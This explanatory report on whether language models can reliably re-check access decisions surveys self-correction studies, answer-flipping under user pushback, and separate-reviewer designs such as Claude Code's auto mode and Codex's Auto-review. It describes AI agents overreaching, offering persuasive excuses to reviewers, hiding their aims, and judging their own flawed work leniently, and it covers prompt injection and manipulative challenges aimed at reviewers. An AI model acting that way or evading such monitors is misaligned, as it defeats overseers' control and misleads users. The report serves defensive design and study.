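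The contact's decisions can also improve the criteria. After a few night-time calls, the household would have its own examples of what is and isn't an emergency, the kind of material that helped the models in Beno's test. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) similarly uses judges' reasons from past rulings to work out what vague legal terms cover.

More detailed criteria can still be wrong, and agreement between models won't reveal it. When Rhodes gave his four models a longer guide with worked examples, they became unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed on. They were right on 57.7% of these. Answering "a fixed check is enough" every time would have been right on 74.6%. His task was classifying rules, not recognising emergencies, but the same could happen with E3. The household should therefore compare the model's findings with cases its own members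 have decided, not with a second model's opinion.

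## Asking the model to re-check its own decision

The model will sometimes give the wrong answer to E3, the household's question about an ordinary explanation for the fall alert. The last two steps of LACE's prompt, the review and the correction, are meant to catch such mistakes. Without new information, these steps work only if the model can recognise a mistake it has just made. Researchers have tested this ability many times on mathematics, logic and reading, but hardly ever on access requests.

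### Early claims that self-critique helps

In 2023, several groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. In the best-known method, Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), the same model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, repeating the last two steps if necessary. The researchers hoped that spotting an error would be easier than avoiding one.

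In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments of this kind. A model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and then answered again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
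| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its first drop in mathematics amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on the common-sense questions is far too large to be due to chance. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

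Two of the earlier methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the model's answer was right, the review ended, and if it was wrong, the model tried again. A review therefore couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one, and a request to try again revealed that the answer was wrong. With the same help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. A system that decides access requests can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answers.

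Self-Refine's gain on one writing task had a different cause. The model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that all of them were required. In the review, the model had to identify the missing concepts, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any review and fell to 75.1% after one. LACE's prompt has a similar weakness, because it leaves conflicts between policies to the review.

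In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where a model can check an answer piece by piece. Self-correction also worked when models had reliable outside feedback or had been trained on a lot of data.

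### Finding the error and fixing it

Kamoi and colleagues traced most of the failures to models' poor criticism of their own answers. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had already studied finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if there was one. GPT-4 did best at finding that step or recognising that there was none, but it was right only 52.9% of the time. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on the tasks they labelled.

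Fixing a known error went better. Software discarded the faulty step, and PaLM 2 wrote a different one and finished the solution. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the error's location mattered.

Models also reported mistakes in correct solutions more often when the prompt asked for a reasoned check of every step instead of one verdict on the whole solution. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, so a prompt that re-checks ten policies one by one would have the same problem.

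*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested detection and correction separately on 500 harder school-mathematics problems. The percentages below are shares of each model's wrong answers.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Model recognised the answer as wrong | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Model corrected it when asked to check | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
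| Model corrected it after guessing where the error was | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many answers as it recognised as wrong, probably because it was solving the problems again and sometimes getting them right. GPT-3.5's 81.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because the test included only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

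Li concludes that the strongest model, DeepSeek, corrects the smallest share of its errors, perhaps because its remaining errors are the difficult ones. That is plausible, but DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 35%. Li also reports that hints about the error's location hurt all three models, although DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. These hints were the models' own guesses, whereas Tyen and colleagues gave the true locations, so the two results don't conflict.

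### When a re-check pays

A re-check can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, and what it does to accuracy depends on how many there are of each. Let *A* be the share of decisions that are right the first time (not the cost of a false allow, as earlier). The recovery rate *R* is the share of wrong decisions that the re-check makes right, and the harm rate *H* is the share of right decisions that it makes wrong. The re-check gains (1 − *A*)*R* and loses *AH*, so

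change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*.

Accuracy rises only if

*H* < *R*(1 − *A*) / *A*.

DeepSeek-V3 got 88% of the requests right in LACE's test. Out of 1,000 decisions at that accuracy, 120 are wrong, and a re-check with a recovery rate of 35% fixes 42 of them. The re-check improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 42 of the 880 right decisions, which means a harm rate below 4.8%. For a system that is right 99% of the time, only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong. The same re-check fixes 3.5 of them on average, so its harm rate has to stay below 0.35%, or about one right decision in 280.

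The more accurate the first decisions are, the harder it is for a re-check to improve them. Tyen and colleagues illustrate this with a task that involves tracking shuffled objects. At the rates they measured for correcting wrong answers and making right answers wrong, re-checking would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but would lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports two results that show how the effect of a re-check depends on the model's initial accuracy. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 17.4% of the time at first. The re-check fixed 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, which raised accuracy by 25.5 points. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 70B started at 89.3%. Its re-check also fixed 35.0% of the errors and spoiled only 5.4% of the right answers, but accuracy fell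 by 1.1 points because the model had far more right answers to spoil than errors to fix.

### Where re-checking helps newer models

The results since 2023 are more favourable than the early ones, at least for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles and two hard question sets. Solving each puzzle means setting every variable to true or false so that all the conditions in a list hold. Finding the values is difficult, but checking them only requires going through the list.

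Re-checking removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the question sets, it changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts for two of the models. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, of which only the multiple-choice part is used here, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

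| Test and model | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Logic puzzles, Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| BBEH, Gemini Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
| HLE, Gemini Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

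Accuracy rose after self-correction in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test that the study scored this way. But many of the gains on the question sets came from low starting points. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77% of its right answers on HLE and still improved, because it had started with only 11% right. The questions were multiple-choice, so many of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

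When Gemini 3 Pro re-checked its answers on the part of BBEH without answer options, it fixed 9% of its errors and changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. This raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. If a model with the same two rates started at 99%, re-checking would lower its accuracy by about 0.4 points.

Within BBEH, the re-check helped most on the types of problem whose answers are easiest to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Two other models rated how verifiable each type was, so this is only a rough measure. The gains were negligible or negative on problems such as recommending a film, which have little to verify and need little reasoning. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

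Zhang covers more models (29), but only open ones. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and in 9 of 26 on a test of cause and correlation. BoolQ is probably the closest of the three to reading a policy. Twelve of its 20 drops were smaller than one point, but several models lost between 4 and 10 points, and the largest gain was only 1.7.

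The gains in mathematics also call for some caution. Qwen2.5 72B started at 40.9% and Llama 3.1 8B at 17.4%, far below what these models score when they can write out their working. The second pass may have helped partly because the first left too little room for working, much as Self-Refine's review made up for an incomplete prompt.

### Wording the re-check

The wording of the instruction affects how often a model changes its answer. Huang and colleagues tried three versions on GPT-4 Turbo, which had answered 84.0% of the common-sense questions correctly. Its score fell to 81.5% with the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", and to 74.5% with one that told it to determine whether the answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems. No version was consistently best. Of the three, the "verify" prompt reduced Llama 2's accuracy the least in mathematics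 but the most on common-sense questions.

Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, using the same first answers each time. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and a neutral one asked it to double-check and change only what the passage contradicted. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. The forceful "switch" instructions turned more correct answers into errors than they corrected. A prompt that ends with "find the errors in your decision" implies that there are errors, so the model may report some even when the decision is correct.

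For arithmetic, Zhang used a stricter instruction: "Act as a verifier, not a fresh solver." The previous answer stands unless the model can name a concrete contradiction, and the model must reply with KEEP or CHANGE. For E3, a similar prompt might read:

```
Your finding for E3 was "cannot tell".
Keep it unless an entry in the records below contradicts it.
To change it, quote the entry and its time.
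Reply KEEP, or reply CHANGE with the new finding and the quotation.
```

If the model must support a changed decision with a quotation from the records, software can reject the change when the quotation isn't there. Zhang didn't test this requirement, so whether it lowers the harm rate is unknown.

The software also needs a rule for replies it can't read. In one of Zhang's mathematics runs, the model gave an explicit KEEP on 869 of 1,319 problems, and the software kept the answer by default on another 432. No answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the default rule contributed to that at least as much as the model's judgement did. For the bedroom camera, keeping the first finding by default is safe only if that finding doesn't open the camera. If it does, the software should call the household's contact instead.

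One round of re-checking is probably enough. GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell again with the second review, and every further round gives the model another chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. The older models in Li's experiment corrected over 60% of their errors within three rounds in two cases out of three, but the experiment started only from wrong answers, so it could not show whether three rounds would also have spoiled right ones.

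### Models trained to correct themselves

Training might produce a reliable self-check if prompting doesn't. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it re-checked its answers. The model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers. The prompt included the sentence "There might be an error in the solution above", which may have encouraged the model to change its answers.

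Simply rewarding the model for a correct second attempt didn't teach it to correct itself. It learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone, which earns the same reward. The researchers' method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to those of the original model. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

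bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is α for fixing an error, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The training mostly taught the model not to change correct answers. It cut the harm rate from 30% to 2.3% but raised the recovery rate only from about 10% to 14.5%.

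Reasoning models often go back over their steps before answering. That should leave a separate re-check with less to find, which Stav and colleagues offer as one explanation for Gemini Pro's small gains. In Zhang's mathematics test, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 92.5% on its first attempts, and its re-check corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 right answers wrong. However, about half of the first attempts had hit a length limit, so this wasn't a fair test of a model that has finished reasoning. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, and it remains unknown whether an extra re-check helps them.

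### Counting false allows separately

Accuracy treats every error alike. Zhang suggests giving harm more weight than recovery, but an access system also needs to know which way each decision changed. Suppose a false allow is *w* times as bad as a false deny. The re-check then changes the total cost by

*w* × (false allows introduced − false allows fixed) + (false denies introduced − false denies fixed).

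Take 1,000 requests with 880 right first decisions, and a re-check that fixes 42 errors and introduces 22. These numbers are invented:

| | Fixed | Introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False allows | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| False denies | 36 | 8 | −28 |
| All errors | 42 | 22 | −20 |

Accuracy rises from 88% to 90%, with 28 fewer false denies but 8 more false allows. If a false allow is nine times as bad as a false deny, the weighted error total rises by 9 × 8 − 28 = 44. This re-check reduces the total only if *w*, the weight of a false allow relative to a false deny, is below 3.5.

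The designer can prevent such new false allows by re-checking only approvals. If a share *P* of the approvals is right, and the re-check catches a share *R* of the wrong ones, it pays as long as it blocks less than

*wR*(1 − *P*) / *P*

of the right ones. With *P* at 99%, *R* at 35% and *w* at 9, the limit is 3.2% instead of 0.35%. The weights can also point the other way, though. When the resident may be lying injured, a false deny could be the worse error, and a re-check that blocks an approval should lead to a call to the contact, not a refusal.

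A re-check may also look more effective than it is because it makes a model more cautious. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked small models questions about people of different ages, religions and so on. Telling Mistral 7B not to rely on stereotypes raised its score on the age questions from 58.6% to 87.0%. But the text never gave enough information to answer, so the correct response was always "unknown", and anything that made the model choose it more often would have raised the score. Similarly, if an access test contained only forbidden requests, a re-check that simply made the model refuse more often would improve its score.

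In a related test with short texts, the models' revisions generally made the text less toxic, but the models often couldn't tell which of two of their own versions was less toxic. A better second answer therefore doesn't prove that the model recognised what was wrong with its first.

### Which policy checks a model could re-check

None of these experiments used household policies, so how they apply to the caregiver's request is an inference. That inference rests mainly on Stav and colleagues' finding that re-checking works best when the model can compare its answer with explicit conditions.

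| Check | What the model can compare | Likely value of a re-check |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P4: camera, hour, account status | Each field of the request with the policy | High for a model, but a rule engine makes no such errors |
| P2 and P3: which one takes priority | The household's combining rule, if it has written one | Low without the rule; code can apply it once written |
| E3: whether the model overlooked a record | Each entry in the day's records with the finding | Moderate |
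| E3: whether the loose sensor explains the alert | Nothing beyond the model's own judgement | Low |
| P3 without criteria: whether this is an emergency | No stated standard | Low |

Ordinary software already handles the checks that most resemble the logic puzzles. The one remaining fairly good use for a re-check is to search the records again for something the model missed. If the model answered "met" for E3 but overlooked the afternoon's note about the fall sensor, a second reading could find the note, which would be a concrete reason to change the finding.

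A different kind of question is whether a sensor that someone put back on the wall at 16:30 probably caused an alert at 02:04. A second attempt may give a different answer, but the household has no reason to trust it more than the first. If the two answers differ, the household is better off treating the case as unclear and calling the contact.

### When the applicant argues

A person whom the system has just refused can also prompt a re-check. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged each answer with a short remark that contained no new information. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

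Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The largest drop, 30.1 points, came on legal questions about consumer contracts, the task most like applying a policy. GPT-4 changed its answers on the contract questions less often than most models, but about 95% of its changes were from "no" to "yes". Llama 2 7B nearly always changed from "yes" to "no". GPT-4's pattern would be the more dangerous one in an access system, because it would turn denials into approvals.

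Most, but not all, newer models are better at keeping a right answer when challenged. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine reasoning models over eight rounds whenever their first answer was right. GPT-5.1 gave up a right answer at least once on 33 of 578 questions (6%), DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643 (40%) and Claude 4.5 on 347 of 664 (52%). Proposing a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model. Claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective, although claiming a doctorate had worked well in 2023.

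The models usually returned to the right answer later, but this helps less when the decision controls access to a camera, because one mistaken "allow" is enough to grant it.

Arguments seem to change models' answers more effectively than pressure does. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and a one-sentence argument was about as effective as a ten-sentence one. The figure rose to 30.4% when the prompt said that GPT-5.1 had written the argument in an earlier session. All seven models ran with their reasoning switched off, which probably made them easier to persuade. An applicant could still try falsely attributing an argument to the model by writing, "You told me earlier that this counts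 as an emergency."

A model also needs to be able to change its decision, because a refused applicant is sometimes right. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested how two small models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, responded to wrong and correct challenges. After a wrong challenge, they ended on the right answer 53% and 25% of the time, respectively. When their first answer was wrong and the challenge was correct, those figures were 84% and 93%. The models mostly gave in, and neither training for accuracy nor SCoRe changed this.

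The researchers then trained each model to argue against its own answers and rule on the argument, rewarding correct rulings and correct final answers. After training, the models kept about 89% of their right answers when wrongly challenged, but accepted correct challenges only 53% and 55% of the time. Overall accuracy after a challenge rose by 12 to 15 points. Even so, an applicant who correctly challenged a wrong decision would now lose almost half the time, whereas before training the model would usually have accepted the challenge.

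Separating facts from persuasion avoids much of this trade-off. If the caregiver replies "Are you sure?", the software doesn't need to send the message to the model. If she replies that she can hear the resident calling for help, that is new information, and the software calls the contact under the household's broader rule about serious danger. If she says the sensor log is out of date, the software can fetch it again. The model then judges the new evidence in a fresh prompt that leaves out the earlier exchange.

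*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models under pressure, describes cases where a model's written reasoning still reaches the right answer but its final answer is wrong. This is another reason to let code combine the findings for E1 to E3.

The household also needs to limit repeated requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

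1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Until a record changes or the caregiver reports something new, the software should return the earlier refusal without asking the model again.

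## Giving the check to a separate reviewer

With LACE's prompt, the model makes its decision and reviews it in the same response. Software could instead copy the records and the decision into a new prompt and send it to the same model or a different one. Several experiments have tested whether reviewing the decision in a separate prompt changes the verdict.

### Judging the same work as one's own or someone else's

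Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical mistakes in two places. In one version the user's message contained the mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, the model's own answer began with it, and the model carried on writing from there. The test covered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-mathematics problems with planted errors and 448 problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui then calculated

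blind spot = 1 − (success after own error) / (success after user's error),

where success means reaching the right answer despite the mistake. A model that succeeds 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but 28% of the time when the error is in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models without built-in reasoning averaged 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

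This matters less for current models than you would expect from the headline number. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, probably because their training data contains many examples of a model correcting itself. Tsui also didn't tell the models to review anything, whereas LACE's prompt includes that instruction. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made unprompted, presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Moving an answer into a new prompt can't help much if the model doesn't recognise the mistake there either.

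*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to LACE's review, because the models did have to give a judgement. Ten models rated computer code or risky actions in a new conversation, in a follow-up to the conversation that produced the work, or within the same response, which is where LACE puts its review. For code, the researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that failed. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 in the same response.

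The loss came mainly from rating bad work too generously. In one code-review test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch containing a planted security flaw when it judged the patch as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had disclosed the document itself earlier.

Telling the model who wrote the patch changed its ratings by only about half a point out of ten, so adding "another model wrote this" to a self-check is unlikely to fix it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably help either.

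The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5 patches that had been inserted as its own earlier answers, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A designer who tests LACE's review on a prepared set of wrong decisions could therefore get a good result even if the review works poorly on decisions the model has actually made.

A new conversation doesn't make a model a good reviewer, though. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared four kinds of review by the same model. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

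| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions as well | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that the records of one run couldn't be verified, excluded it, and withdrew two of the three claims. The remaining claim is that a second review did better in a new session than in the old one. All four methods missed more than 70% of the errors. The model hadn't made the planted errors itself, so this test may understate the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

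A new prompt is still worth using for an authorisation decision. It takes one more call, and Khullar and colleagues describe the failures they found as relatively easy to avoid this way.

### The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode separates the reviewer from the agent whose actions it judges. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files or editing code inside the project. For other actions, a separate model call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides in two stages whether to allow them.

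The first stage answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". Actions it allows go ahead. If it blocks an action, the model receives the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

| Test set and type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
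|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: false denies | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: false allows | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: false allows | 1.8% | 5.7% |

It may seem odd that careful reasoning more than doubled the false allows. But the second stage reads only blocked actions, so the only change it can make is to release one. Let *d* be the first stage's false-deny rate and *a* its false-allow rate. If the second stage releases a share *g* of the wrongly blocked actions and a share *b* of the rightly blocked ones, then

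false denies = *d*(1 − *g*)

false allows = *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

Since *g* and *b* can't be negative, false denies can't rise and false allows can't fall. Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions and 11% of the overreaching ones. It was fairly good at telling them apart, but it still raised the false-allow rate. Better reasoning could have made that increase smaller, but it could not have brought the rate below the 6.6% that the first stage had already let through.

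A review of approvals works the other way round, because it can only stop things.

| Decisions the second pass reads | False allows | False denies |
|---|---|---|
| Only denials | Rise or stay the same | Fall or stay the same |
| Only approvals | Fall or stay the same | Rise or stay the same |
| Both | Could move either way | Could move either way |

Whether Anthropic's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many actions overstep. If one in 1,000 does and the rates in the table apply, then for every 100,000 actions the second stage avoids blocking about 8,100 harmless ones and lets through about 10 more harmful ones. That is worthwhile unless a false allow is nearly 800 times as bad as a false deny. If one action in ten oversteps, the break-even ratio falls to about 7, and the second stage would do more harm than good at the nine-to-one ratio used earlier for access requests.

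The 17% is also imprecise, because with a sample of 52 actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The design guarantees the direction of the change, but its size is uncertain.

### Keeping the agent's reasons from the reviewer

The reviewer in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software removes everything the agent wrote about those commands because Anthropic wanted the reviewer to judge what the agent did rather than how the agent explained it. An agent can produce convincing excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action.

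The software also removes the commands' output, so the reviewer can't read and follow instructions that an attacker may have put in a web page or file.

Anthropic tried other combinations but published no figures for them. Adding the agent's text and the returned results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. Showing only the commands produced the fewest false allows, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

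Removing results also removes evidence the reviewer may need. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a list or made it up. In tests of unstated limits by Yang and colleagues, even when the rule was stated, models couldn't apply it to a numbered job until they saw who owned the job.

A reviewer can also mistake a model's words for the user's. When one agent delegates work to another, its instructions appear where the second agent would normally find the user's request, so the whole task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the first agent delegates the task, while it is still clear that the agent chose it, and again when the second agent returns its results.

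### Strengthening the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on two weeks of testing by Apollo Research, a British AI-safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the attacks the reviewer missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

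Apollo then used a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had no access to the separate set, this is fairly good evidence that the changes did more than block the attacks Apollo had shared.

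This change could reduce false allows because it altered the information behind the original judgement, whereas a second pass only rechecks blocked actions. Anthropic didn't report whether the new version also blocked more harmless actions. The drop from 12% to 7% doesn't mean that the earlier 17% had improved, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 earlier actions came from agents that were trying to help.

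Anthropic also took some decisions away from the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer is now meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This rule is like P4 in the household's policies, which no emergency can override.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer, which runs on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting.

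In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

These numbers show that the reviewer rarely interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure mistakes, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly synthetic tests, in which the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of attacks of three kinds that used hidden instructions. The catch rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when other kinds were included, such as destructive deletions, although the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

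One reason to use a separate agent as the reviewer is that developers train the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a permission limit as an obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether the action should run, which also makes it easier to test and improve separately.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. An agent deliberately hiding its aims could also write a harmless-looking request.

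Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and the results of earlier commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. The extra information should help with questions such as who owns a job, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's framing and to hostile text.

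Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without Auto-review was 19.03%, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of the successful attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

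### A generator and a verifier for database queries

Coding agents and access systems face different risks, so the database study *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, first published in October 2025, is a closer comparison. Besides the single prompt and the fine-tuned models discussed earlier, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested a two-step design. A generator writes the query without seeing the permissions, and a verifier then decides whether the user may run it.

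The table shows F1 without worked examples in the prompt. Spider and BIRD are collections of databases, and BIRD's are larger, with longer policies.

| Model writing the query | Spider, one prompt | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, one prompt | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
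| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the verifier helped every model, and it helped the weakest one most. When the prompt included examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the verifier on both collections, with its score on Spider falling from 0.832 to 0.775. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B beat all of these on Spider but did much worse on BIRD.

The four scores with a verifier on Spider are almost identical, most likely because GPT-4o-mini did the checking in each case. When Klisura and colleagues replaced the verifier, the scores changed far more than they did when the generator changed:

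| Verifier | F1 on Spider across the four generators |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.871 to 0.883 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.817 to 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.656 to 0.690 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.661 to 0.671 |

The two weakest verifiers may have been nearly useless. If half the requests deserved a particular answer, a program that always gave that answer would have an F1 of 0.667. The value of a separate reviewer therefore depends on the model doing the reviewing, and a weak reviewer can be worse than none. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.797 with a single prompt and 0.675 when Llama checked its queries.

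It is harder to tell which type of error the verifiers made. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* reports that, with the longest policies, the two-step design refused 97.4% of the requests it should have refused, but it also reports a leakage rate (the share of forbidden requests that got through) of 33.0%. Both can't be true, since at most 2.6% could have got through. The figures would be consistent if the precision and recall described permissions instead of refusals, or if "leakage" really counted false denies. This problem doesn't change the ranking of the designs, but it makes the claim that verification reduces false allows less secure.

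The study also can't show that separation itself caused the improvement, because the verifier had an easier task. It judged a finished query, which names every table and column it uses, while the single model had to work out from a question which tables and columns its query would need.

Klisura and colleagues also tested less clear-cut permissions, where the model could grant full access, grant partial access or refuse. GPT-4o-mini wrote an access plan, and a second call checked it against fixed rules. The average F1 over the three answers rose from 0.288 to 0.379 on the easiest requests and from 0.195 to 0.253 on the hardest. The check helped, but the system was still far too unreliable to control access.

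### Choosing the same model or a different one

The evidence favours using a different model as the reviewer, provided it is capable enough. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share that were right before checking. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

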